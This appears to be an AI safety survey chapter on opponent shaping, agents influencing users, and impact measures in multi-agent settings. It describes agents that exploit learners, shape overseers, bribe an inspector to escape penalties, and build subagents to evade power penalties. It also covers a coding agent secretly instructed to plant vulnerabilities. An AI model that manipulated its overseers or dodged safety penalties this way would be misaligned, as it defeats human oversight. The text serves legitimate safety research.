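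In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) treated the whole process of learning as a larger game. Each move is the choice of a policy for an entire episode of the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent then updates its own policy, and the shaper, called M-FOS, chooses again. This repeats 100 times. M-FOS learns by trial and error which choices bring the highest total reward, so it accounts for their long-term effects without needing a model of the opponent's learning rule. In these small games, however, it could see the opponent's current policy.

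Against a naive learner, M-FOS scored −0.51 a round and its opponent −2.14, less than the opponent would have got by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between partial and outright exploitation, so that the learner always adjusted too late. M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when it was optimised with a genetic algorithm. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, the two scored equally.

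M-FOS also rediscovered extortion, a strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson published in 2012. An extortioner keeps its own gain over mutual defection at a fixed multiple of its partner's. If the multiple is 2, a partner who always cooperates gets −1.4 and the extortioner gets −0.8. The partner would get −1 under fair cooperation, but −1.4 is still 0.6 better than mutual defection, so a learner that follows its own gradient will learn to cooperate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes LOLA and M-FOS as spontaneously rediscovering game-theoretic strategies, since nobody had programmed tit-for-tat or extortion into them.

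Two M-FOS agents cooperated with each other, earning −1.01 each. This took a training schedule that began with naive opponents and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents.

LOLA also models its opponent wrongly whenever the opponent is shaping too. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent assumes that it can steer the other without having to adapt in turn. Lu and colleagues showed that this can end badly in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head for each other. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −100. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, because each went straight to try to teach the other to swerve. Papoudakis and colleagues report a fix, Stable Opponent Shaping, which balances LOLA with pure prediction and has a convergence guarantee.

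### Building reciprocity into the update

A newer family of methods rewards reciprocity more directly. An agent's advantage, A, is the amount by which an action's Q-value exceeds the average for its policy in that situation, and standard methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced agent 1's advantage at step t with

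A₁(t) + βγ S₁(t) A₂(t), where S₁(t) = Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k), summed over the earlier steps k < t.

S₁ is a discounted record of how well agent 1 has recently done, A₂ is the other agent's advantage, and β sets the strength of the shaping. The derivation assumes that the other agent maximises its own return and chooses actions with higher Q-values more often, according to a specific exponential formula.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9, and an action lowers agent 1's advantage by one unit and raises agent 2's by one unit. If S₁ is 2, the new value is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1 = 0.8, so the action becomes more likely. If S₁ is −2, the value is −2.8 and the action becomes much less likely. The agent learns to do favours after good treatment and withhold them after bad treatment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting behaviour resembled tit-for-tat.

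Duque and colleagues also proved that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so it does not disturb agents that have reached one. But permanent mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, and the term does not lead agents out of it.

A simpler way to get cooperation is to train every agent on the sum of everyone's rewards. In a bargaining game, agents that Duque and colleagues trained this way did well with each other, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by an agent that always defected. In a harder test, seven agents picked apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five were copies of the agent under test and two were exploiters. Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63 each and PPO agents 0.94, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the score of an agent trained as an exploiter.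 These figures are for the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may be worse.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a simulated economy of companies and investors facing climate risk. Agents trained with it ended with more total wealth than PPO agents. But this result comes from a modified simulation that made each dollar of climate spending 70 times more effective. In the original, private and common interests hardly conflicted.

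### Language models as shapers and as targets

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a small language model, gemma-2-2b-it, as a shaper. Its partner was a naive learner built on the same model, which updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward over all of them. Its prompt included a running count of past outcomes, which showed the effects of its partner's learning but not the partner's weights or learning rule. The table gives average rewards per round.

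| Game | Each of two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper does best from mutual cooperation | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the first three games, the shaper took nearly all the available payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cut its cooperation sharply at first, held it for a while at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. A naive learner given a similar summary in its prompt could not do the same, so the extra information does not explain the shaper's results.

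In the last two rows, the same algorithm helped its partner. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt the stag together, but 90% of naive pairs hunted hares instead. In the last row, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the shaper's reward, making mutual cooperation its best outcome. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs did not achieve this, because at equilibrium the shaper then cooperated while its partner defected. All these results come from one small model limited to single-token answers, and nobody knows yet whether free conversation makes shaping easier or harder.

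Standard reinforcement learning can also teach language models to exploit others. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models in three two-player games, one of which let the players exchange messages before dividing coins. The models tended to cooperate at first, but training made them greedy in all three games. They could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a capable model running at a low reasoning setting, because it was too cooperative.

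LOLA was impractical here because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment instead, and the resulting models cooperated with each other and resisted greedy opponents, including one that kept learning while they stayed fixed. Training the models required the other agents' rewards, but running them afterwards did not. A designer has this information when a model trains against copies of itself, but probably not when the other agents belong to another firm.

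### When extortion turns into cooperation

Weis and colleagues tested an explanation of why shapers exploit naive learners but often cooperate with each other. They trained agents on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, using networks that remember the whole game. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple strategies with random probabilities of cooperating. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it faced.

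To do well against the random strategies, an agent had to identify its opponent during the game and adapt. It therefore learned within each game even when its weights were fixed, and this made it vulnerable to extortion. When Weis and colleagues trained two extortioners against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents trained in the mixed population from the start also came to cooperate, on average over ten random seeds.

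Without the random strategies, the agents ended in mutual defection. More surprisingly, they also did so when they received a label identifying the opponent, probably because an agent with the label doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the other agent has nothing to shape. The shift from extortion to cooperation is also somewhat fragile. With A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, some pairs of extortioners began to cooperate but later returned to defection.

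Shaping tends to produce cooperation when each agent can shape the other, and extortion when only one can and it looks far enough ahead. The outcome also depends on the game. A shaper in the stag hunt gains by helping its partner, while two shapers in Chicken can ruin each other. The one-sided case is probably more important for safety, because a monitor that retrains on records of an agent's behaviour is a naive learner that doesn't try to shape the agent in return, and so is a person whose habits change as they use the agent.

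*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method for shaping another agent by targeting its beliefs rather than its weights. But in games with hidden roles, the method's results depended heavily on technical settings.

### Influence that nobody designed

The designers of all these shapers intended them to shape other learners, or at least rewarded them for beating one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how similar behaviour can arise by accident. Its main example is a system that recommends news and is scored on how well it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Changing users is a case of auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm's behaviour changes the data it later receives. The incentive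 to change users is present whenever doing so would raise the score, but it stays hidden if the learning method cannot discover the gain.

Krueger and colleagues tested which training methods lead an agent to act on an incentive to influence its future rewards. The agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, where defecting added 0.5 to the current reward and took 1 from the next. The discount factor was 0, so the agent was supposed to ignore the future and defect. Simple learners almost always did. However, large populations often came to cooperate under population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Each learner was still short-sighted, but selection favoured those whose earlier cooperation had raised their current rewards.

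Q-learning failed the test without any such selection. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time, so a discount factor of 0 had not made it indifferent to how its actions affected its own future. An agent that mostly repeats its last move usually gets 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects. Cooperation therefore looks about as good, although defecting would earn a higher reward at any given moment.

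In a simulated news service, population-based training made recommendations more accurate, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. This additional change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that more capable systems are more likely to learn to influence users in this way. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so the result shows how training can amplify them but provides little evidence of their size in real services.

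Their remedy, context swapping, repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that any later benefit from its actions there goes to another learner. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma, except that some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news service.

### Moving a safety signal by moving other agents

Many safety methods subtract a penalty C from an agent's return, with some weight λ. If C depends on how another agent behaves, the shaping term becomes

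η(∇₂V₁ − λ∇₂C)(∇₁∇₂V₂).

Suppose the agent's task doesn't depend on θ₂, so ∇₂V₁ is zero. Then only the penalty gives the agent a reason to influence the other learner.

For example, suppose the cleaner does 1 unit of damage each day. An inspector overlooks a share θ₂ of it, so the cleaner receives a penalty of 1 − θ₂. The cleaner can also do the inspector favours, θ₁, which reduces its own reward by θ₁²/2. The inspector's leniency adjusts to the favours as the courier's boxes adjusted to the shelf space, and the equations are the same apart from a constant. A naive cleaner does no favours and receives the full penalty of 1. A LOLA cleaner does a few and receives a penalty of 0.9. A cleaner that looks far ahead sets θ₁ to 1 and receives no penalty, although it does as much damage as before.

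The same algebra applies to a limit on accidents that other agents help cause, to the approval of a person who gets used to the agent, and to an impact baseline that includes other agents' habits. Whether an agent takes advantage of this depends on how far ahead it looks and how quickly the others adapt.

A designer can try to make one of the two factors zero. The first factor is zero if neither the task nor the penalty depends on what other agents do, but this rules out most forms of human judgement. The second is zero if the agent's behaviour never influences what the overseer learns. Freezing the overseer would achieve this, but the overseer would become outdated as the agent changes. If the overseer is a language model, freezing its weights may not be enough, because it can still adapt within a conversation. Making the agent short-sighted leaves both factors in place and assumes that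 the agent won't learn to exploit them, an assumption that failed for Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner.

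## Checking an impact measure: whose effects are counted

An impact measure compares what happens with a baseline, an imagined course of events. To use one among other agents, a designer has to decide what those agents do in the baseline. That choice determines which of their actions the measure penalizes the agent for.

### Two penalties

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures impact by what the agent could still achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the designer choose a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the Q-value of action a under the best policy for goal i, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

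Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the goals i.

The agent then maximises R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the cleaner has three auxiliary goals, with values of 5, 8 and 7 if it does nothing now and 0, 8 and 7.5 if it breaks the vase. The penalty is 5 + 0 + 0.5 = 5.5 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, breaking the vase subtracts about 0.18 from the cleaner's reward. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough in their gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares).

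Relative reachability counts the states that the agent can still get to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define R(x; y) as 1 if the world is already in state y, with a discount for every step that the best policy needs to get there from x. If s_t is the current state and s′_t the baseline state, the penalty is

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0), summed over all states s.

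This formula penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains because an agent about to be shut down gains abilities by hiding, which a penalty on losses alone would not discourage. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests of both measures with an inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the off switch, while agents penalized for every change did not.

Both measures assume a single transition rule that includes the behavior of any other agents. Turner and colleagues proved that Q-learning converges to the correct AUP values, but their proof, like the ordinary convergence theorem, covers only a fixed MDP. If one auxiliary goal is success at the joint task with the alternating partner described earlier, the estimate for that goal and the resulting penalty never settle. The convergence guarantee for learned AUP therefore fails when other agents' behavior keeps changing. An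 agent with a perfect model of the other agents avoids this problem, but its designer still has to choose a baseline.

### What the others do in the imagined world

The simplest baseline for an impact measure is the starting state, which gives the agent a reason to resist other agents' changes, as Amodei and colleagues warned. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With this baseline, both relative reachability and a version of the AUP penalty led the agent to take the dish away, because eating the sushi is irreversible. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish on the belt.

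Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, found the same failure in a richer world based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Their agents earned points for building some patterns and removing others, and lost points for every cell that differed from its starting state. In some levels, objects called spawners randomly create new living cells. There the penalty grew soon after the start whatever the agent did, and its randomness obscured the reward for the task. Agents with the penalty did more damage to the changing patterns than agents without it, because they destroyed new growth to restore the original state. In an otherwise empty region, they would destroy the spawners. SafeLife 1.0 has no tasks with several agents, but a spawner follows a fixed random rule and so behaves like a fixed agent. The starting-state baseline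 therefore fails even at the mildest of the four grades.

The inaction baseline is the course of events in which the agent never acts. The customer eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the measure gives the agent no reason to stop this. The measure also doesn't count changes made by drifting agents. If the courier's owner revises the timetable every month regardless of what the courier does, the revision happens in the baseline as well. Reactions to the agent are counted, because they don't happen in the baseline.

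Another known fault of this baseline is offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own effects. In a second conveyor-belt world, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded the agent for saving a vase that would otherwise fall off the end and break. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the baseline. Offsetting is sometimes desirable. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it before the wind knocks something over. But Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that reversing an old change can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

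Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. They chose it partly to allow for the responses of other agents, such as humans. Once somebody has reacted to the agent, the reaction is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to undo it. Taken literally, though, the baseline misses delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. The penalty for disabling it at the first step is only 1, because the agent could still do so at the second. With γ at 0.996, a comparison with actually being shut down would give a penalty of 250. A rollout corrects this by simulating what follows if the agent acts now and then does nothing, and comparing it with a simulation in which the agent does nothing from the start.

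Rollouts have to predict how everyone else will behave. This was easy in the published tests because the people in the gridworlds pace back and forth, wait for a pallet or eat sushi, and none of them learns. Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless, but Lindner and colleagues note that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it stops acting.

### A neighbour who learns

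Suppose an agent and its neighbour share a stock of 20 units, and the neighbour takes 1 unit a round. The agent takes 2 units once, in the first round. The neighbour sees this and takes 2 units in every later round.

If the agent had done nothing, 15 units would be left after five rounds. If the agent had acted and the neighbour had kept to its old habit, 13 would be left, an effect of 2. Instead, the neighbour takes 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9, which leaves 20 − 2 − 9 = 9, an effect of 6. The neighbour took the additional 4 units, but it would not have taken them if the agent had done nothing.

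If the neighbour learns, the effect also depends on when the measurement stops. It is 2 after one round, 6 after five and 10 after nine, by which time a single unit remains. If the neighbour never learns, the effect is 2 after any number of rounds. A designer who picks a rollout length for a world without learners is therefore also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much of a lasting new habit the agent is penalised for.

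The table gives the penalty for four courses of action. The penalty is one point for each unit by which the stock is below the baseline after five rounds. In the last column, the designer calculates the stock as if the neighbour had kept its old habit. "Locks out" means the agent stops the neighbour from taking anything more.

| What the agent does | Units left | Charge from starting state | Charge from inaction, neighbour learns | Charge from inaction, neighbour held fixed |
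|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes 2 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Takes 2, then locks the neighbour out after round one | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Locks the neighbour out at once | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the baseline is the starting state, locking the neighbour out reduces an agent's penalty by 5 points, even if the agent has no use for the stock. If the baseline is inaction, an agent that leaves the stock alone has no penalty, so it has no such reason to lock the neighbour out. But for an agent that has taken its 2 units, locking the neighbour out reduces the penalty by 6 points if the agent is penalised for the neighbour's learning, and by only 2 if it isn't.

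Penalizing gains as well as losses doesn't remove this incentive. The agent would then get a penalty of 2 for leaving 17 units instead of 15. It could avoid the penalty by letting the neighbour take 2 more units in the second round and locking the neighbour out afterwards, which leaves exactly 15. Penalizing gains also gives the agent a reason to stop a neighbour who responds by restocking the shelf.

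### Clinginess and scapegoating

In 2018, AI safety researchers named the two ways this can go wrong. An agent is clingy if it prevents other people's effects as well as its own, as when the agent locks its neighbour out. It scapegoats if it gets others to do damage that it would be penalised for doing itself.

To see the second, suppose the agent's job is to make space, so it gets a reward of 1 for every extra unit that disappears from the shelf and a penalty of 1.5 for every unit of impact. If the penalty covers all effects, no removal is worthwhile. If it leaves out the effects of the neighbour's choices, the agent can take 2 units for a penalty of 3, the neighbour's new habit removes 4 more, and the agent gains 6 − 3 = 3 overall. A more capable agent could use threats or persuasion to the same end.

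A designer might try to separate the agent's effects from the neighbour's by holding the neighbour's choices the same in both worlds. This works in a sense in the stock example, where the agent's share is 2 whether the neighbour has the old habit in both worlds (15 units against 13) or the new one (11 against 9). It fails if the agent pushes a vase within a person's reach and the person breaks it, because the person can't make the same choice in a world where the vase is still out of reach. No vase breaks in that world, so the agent is penalized for the person's decision. The 2018 proposal avoided this by running two simulations at every step, one in which the agent stops after its current action and one in which it stops just before. It penalized the agent only for effects that appeared in the first simulation but not the second, and that also occurred in reality. This method eliminated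 clinginess but still let the agent scapegoat without penalty, and it assumed that the agent could identify all the relevant agents and predict them perfectly.

This suggests a trade-off between protecting people's freedom to act and holding the agent responsible for how it influences them. Critics doubted that the trade-off was so stark. They argued that putting people in stasis is an enormous effect, so an agent penalized for human reactions might instead avoid provoking them. The stock example partly supports them. If taking 2 units is worth 3 to the agent, a penalty of 6 makes it leave the stock alone, while a penalty of 2 does not. But the argument requires a measure that counts the lockout as an impact, and a measure of units on a shelf does not. The reply at the time was that nobody knew how to count "stopping people from having effects" without giving the agent a strong reason to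 offset.

The critics also thought the stepwise method had a deeper problem with delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt gets no penalty when the vase breaks, because by then the breakage is part of the baseline. Penalising the agent when it puts the vase on the belt requires knowing where the belt leads, and in a vase factory it may lead to the next stage of production. Rollouts help with this, and they also change the form of clinginess. The agent no longer gains by suppressing people's reactions after it acts, but it gains by choosing actions that people will react to less. Some researchers considered this desirable, since a considerate person does the same. Others feared that the agent would restrict people in advance. The table gives them some support, because an agent that first locks its neighbour out and then takes 2 units leaves 18, and the penalty for losses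 is zero.

Neither side offered a value-free way to distinguish between forcing someone to break a vase and doing something after which they decide to break it. An impact measure therefore needs repair when other agents respond to the agent's actions, and the repair involves judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. A neighbour that shapes the agent's behaviour makes the problem worse. If the agent is penalised for its neighbour's reactions, a neighbour that doubles its own consumption whenever the agent takes from the stock raises the agent's penalty from 2 to 6, and may permanently deter the agent from using the stock.

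*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the lockout directly using empowerment, the amount of information that a person's actions carry about the future state of the world. If the neighbour is equally likely to take 0, 1 or 2 units, and the amount taken can be inferred from the stock, its empowerment over one round is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. After a lockout it is zero. AUP and relative reachability can miss this loss because they track what the agent itself can achieve or reach. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to help one user in gridworlds with a bystander present. In 27–96% of the generated worlds, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant. The bystanders followed fixed policies, so these figures don't account for any adaptation by them.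 A penalty on lost empowerment would also miss some effects. Krakovna and colleagues had considered such a penalty and noted that an agent could destroy one option and create another, leaving the total unchanged.

### Giving weight to other agents' interests

Another repair replaces the question of who caused what with the question of who is better or worse off. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other agents' expected rewards to the agent's own:

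r = α₁r₁ + Σ αᵢE[rᵢ], summed over the other agents i.

The weights α are "caring coefficients". The agent needs only a probability distribution over the others' possible rewards.

In one test, two agents each had to build a box in a workshop with a single key. When the first agent gave no weight to the second's reward, it left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. Returning the key would lower the first agent's score by 1 point and raise the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it once the weight exceeded 1/90. This raised their combined score from −147 to −58. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the second go ahead, which reversed which agent scored higher but left the combined score at −58.

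A large weight can bring clinginess back. In another of the paper's examples, agents take a shortcut through a garden, and its owner loses 20 points each time. An agent that gives the owner a weight of 10 gives up 50 points to build a fence, because it would count a single trespass by a third agent as a loss of 200. The third agent then has to go the long way round. This may be the right outcome, but the agent has constrained one party for the sake of another, and whose interests prevailed depended on the weights. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that suitable weights are hard to choose because agents may measure their rewards on very different scales.

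The method also assumes that the other agents follow fixed policies and do not learn in response. In the stock example, learning would reverse the method's effect. The neighbour's new habit gives it 9 units in five rounds instead of 5, so an agent that cares about the neighbour's reward over that period has a reason to teach it to take more. This harms whoever needs the stock later, and the agent takes that harm into account only if the sum includes those people.

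*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty of this more specific kind on agents built on language models. Some of the favours these agents could do for a colleague were traps that risked harming an absent team. Penalising harm to that team reduced the rate of harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from the agents helping less often.

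### Dividing the blame

When one organisation runs all the agents, it can measure their joint damage and split the bill. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider robots that are harmless alone but not together, such as warehouse robots that block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty P. For each robot it then finds m, the lowest penalty that the robot could have brought about while everyone else's part of the situation stayed the same. If M is the largest possible penalty, the robot's score is, apart from a tiny constant,

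b = ½(M + P − m),

and it pays a share of P in proportion to its score. The robots then plan again, with their tasks still taking priority over avoiding damage.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tried this on two real robots making deliveries. Robots that ignored side effects spent about 40% of their time in harmful states, while robots using the blame method spent about 10%. Robots using a version of the considerate reward did worse than those that ignored side effects, at about 47%, apparently because each robot became less cautious when it bore less of the penalty. The comparison is not entirely fair to the considerate reward, because Rustagi and Saisubramanian had to adapt it for several robots acting at once.

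The blame method is on the scapegoating side of the dilemma. Suppose the monitor applies it to the shared stock, with a joint penalty of 6 that is also the largest possible. Without the agent's 2 units, but with the neighbour's new habit, the penalty would be 4, so the agent's score is ½(6 + 6 − 4) = 4. Had the neighbour kept its old habit, the penalty would be 2, so the neighbour's score is 5. The agent is assigned 4/9 of the penalty, or about 2.67, although none of the 6 units would have gone missing without the agent. A robot that had no way to reduce the damage is also assigned a share, since its score is still M/2.

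Rustagi and Saisubramanian avoid the first problem by assuming that no robot's actions affect another's movements or task reward, and that the robots learn about side effects only from the monitor. These assumptions are reasonable for a warehouse under one owner, but they rule out the kind of influence that makes the stock example difficult, and they require a monitor that already knows which combinations of actions are harmful. An agent that can build or hire another agent has further ways to reduce its penalty.

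### Adjusting the penalty after each loss

All these methods leave open how strong the penalty should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it continuously. Their penalty has the same form as AUP's, but with the scores of a panel of overseers, such as smaller language models, in place of Q-values:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|, summed over the overseers i,

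where a₀ is a safe default action. At each step t the agent picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λₜΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of the action's usefulness. It then observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1, and the strength of the penalty changes by the rule

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where α is the average loss that the designer will tolerate and η is a step size. A bad outcome makes the agent more cautious, and a harmless one makes it slightly bolder.

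Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss over the first n steps is at most

α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1]/n,

where λ₀ is the initial strength and λ̄ is the strength at which the agent always chooses the default. With α = 0.05, η = 0.1, λ₀ = 0 and λ̄ = 2, the bound is 0.26 after 100 steps and about 0.07 after 1,000. They state that it holds for "arbitrary, even adversarial, state sequences". That phrase could cover only oblivious opponents or adaptive ones as well, so the proof is worth checking.

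The proof has two steps. First, adding up the updates shows that the average loss equals α + (λₙ − λ₀)/(ηn). Second, λ can never rise above λ̄ + η, because once it reaches λ̄ the agent chooses the default, the loss is zero and λ stops rising. Neither step depends on where the states come from, so the bound holds for every possible history, including one in which other agents respond to each action or try to shape the agent. As a statement about average loss, the guarantee survives all four grades unchanged, which is rare among the results examined so far.

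The weak point is the second step's assumption that the default action has zero loss in every state. Suppose the default is to take nothing from the shared stock, and the loss counts only what the agent takes. The agent takes 2 units once, for a loss of 1, and then does nothing. Its neighbour empties the stock in round ten instead of round twenty. By then the agent's average loss is 0.1 and falling, so the guarantee holds even though the stock is gone. If the loss includes the neighbour's extra consumption, doing nothing no longer has zero loss. λ then rises without limit, the agent does nothing forever, and the losses continue. The designer again has to decide whose effects to count, this time when defining the loss.

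Like ordinary regret, the bound does not account for how others would have responded to different behaviour. Overman and Bayati add that controlling an average is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. Random errors in reported losses average out, but a hostile agent that can distort each report by up to 0.1 can permanently raise the bound by 0.1.

In the main experiment, a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on 300 real software problems, with secret instructions to plant a vulnerability in about half of its most thorough solutions. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each proposal. With a target of 5%, the system accepted sabotaged code in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55% without oversight. It solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12% for always choosing the safe default and 29% for the agent without oversight. It also stayed within about two percentage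 points of the target when the rate of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. These figures come from replaying saved proposals and scores at different settings, so the agents could not react to the controller. The experiment therefore did not test a saboteur that watches λ and waits for it to fall, although the proof covers that case.

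## Checking an impact measure: work passed to another agent

AUP penalises an agent for changing what that agent could achieve. If a second agent does the work, the first agent's own abilities may not change, in which case the penalty stays at zero. When the first agent builds the second, researchers call the second a subagent.

In 2020 Stuart Armstrong examined this problem in a series of posts, which *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* brings together. A robot, A, is in a gridworld and gets a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The penalty depends on a red button. Stepping on it stands for anything that A should not gain the power to do. Let V be the value of the auxiliary goal "some robot steps on the red button" if A does its best to achieve it. A starts eight steps from the red button, so V is γ⁸, or about 0.43 if γ is 0.9. A can also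 assemble a second robot, B, from nearby parts, and it chooses B's program.

### How the penalty stays at zero

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, A only has to avoid a penalty while building B. Once B exists, A can do nothing forever, which never differs from the baseline. A can avoid the penalty for building B by programming it to wait for two turns and watch. If A heads for the red button, B helps or hinders just enough to leave A's prospects as they were. Otherwise, B can do anything. V therefore never changes, and B soon has no restrictions.

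Rollouts help only if they simulate A doing nothing. If they simulate A following some other policy, A can program B to behave well whenever A follows that policy and to ignore all limits otherwise. If they simulate inaction, B can't tell the simulated world from the real one, and the comparison becomes the ordinary inaction baseline, starting from when A builds B.

That baseline is stricter, because it always compares V with its starting value of 0.43. Suppose the penalty covers only gains in V. A short corridor leads past the red button to the blue one, and a long corridor takes 28 steps but never brings A closer than eight steps to the red button. With a heavy penalty and no B, A must take the long corridor, for a return of 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05. If A instead spends five turns building B, and B takes the short corridor in nine steps, the return is 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. B passes one step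 from the red button, but the penalty is zero because V measures what A could do, and A is still eight steps away.

A has to give up some control for this to work. If B obeyed orders, A could shout "go south" and B would press the red button on the next turn. V would then be 0.9 and the penalty would be 0.47. B isn't entirely free either. If the short corridor ran across the red button and B's program sent it that way, A could get the button pressed just by waiting. V would rise as B approached, so B would have to go the long way too.

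The algebra behind these cases is short. Let v(π, ρ) be the expected return on the auxiliary goal when A follows policy π and B follows policy ρ, and let σ(π) be B's programmed response to π. Then

V = max v(π, σ(π)), over A's policies π, and

W = max v(π, ρ), over the policies of both robots.

The penalty uses V, while W is what the two robots could achieve if both tried, so W is at least as large as V. If b is the baseline value, a penalty on gains, max(V − b, 0), can be zero while W is far above b. Some protection remains, because V is a maximum over policies that include A's actual one, so the return that the robots actually get on the auxiliary goal can't exceed V. The penalty therefore still restricts pressing the button, but no longer restricts being able to press it.

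A penalty on losses works the other way. Since W ≥ V, max(b − W, 0) can't exceed max(b − V, 0), so limiting A's losses also limits the pair's. Suppose A starts 15 steps from the red button and gives its only legs to B. V drops from 0.21 to zero, and A incurs a penalty unless B would still press the button on A's orders, in which case the pair has kept the ability to press it.

The table shows whether a subagent lets A evade each kind of penalty. "Twenty billion questions", an earlier proposal by Armstrong, compares the expected values of a very large number of facts about the world, regardless of which agent changes them.

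| What the penalty covers | Example | Stepwise inaction | Inaction from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world | Twenty billion questions | Evaded | Holds |
| Losses of the agent's own abilities | Relative reachability | Evaded | Holds |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | The half of AUP that limits power | Evaded | Mostly evaded |

Relative reachability and AUP have the same formal weakness, but it matters more for AUP. Relative reachability requires the agent to keep its options, and a subagent doesn't undermine that under the inaction baseline. AUP is also supposed to stop the agent from becoming too powerful, and a subagent does undermine that. The agent, A, can avoid AUP's penalties for both losing and gaining power by shutting itself in a box inside the subagent, B. B promises to obey A in circumstances that will never arise, and is otherwise free to gather power.

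Even without a second robot, A could disable its own ability to turn while walking, then go straight past the red button without ever being able to press it. Armstrong concludes more generally that an agent can evade any penalty on its future options by restricting those options itself. The flaw therefore already exists in the single-agent setting, but a second agent makes it much easier to exploit.

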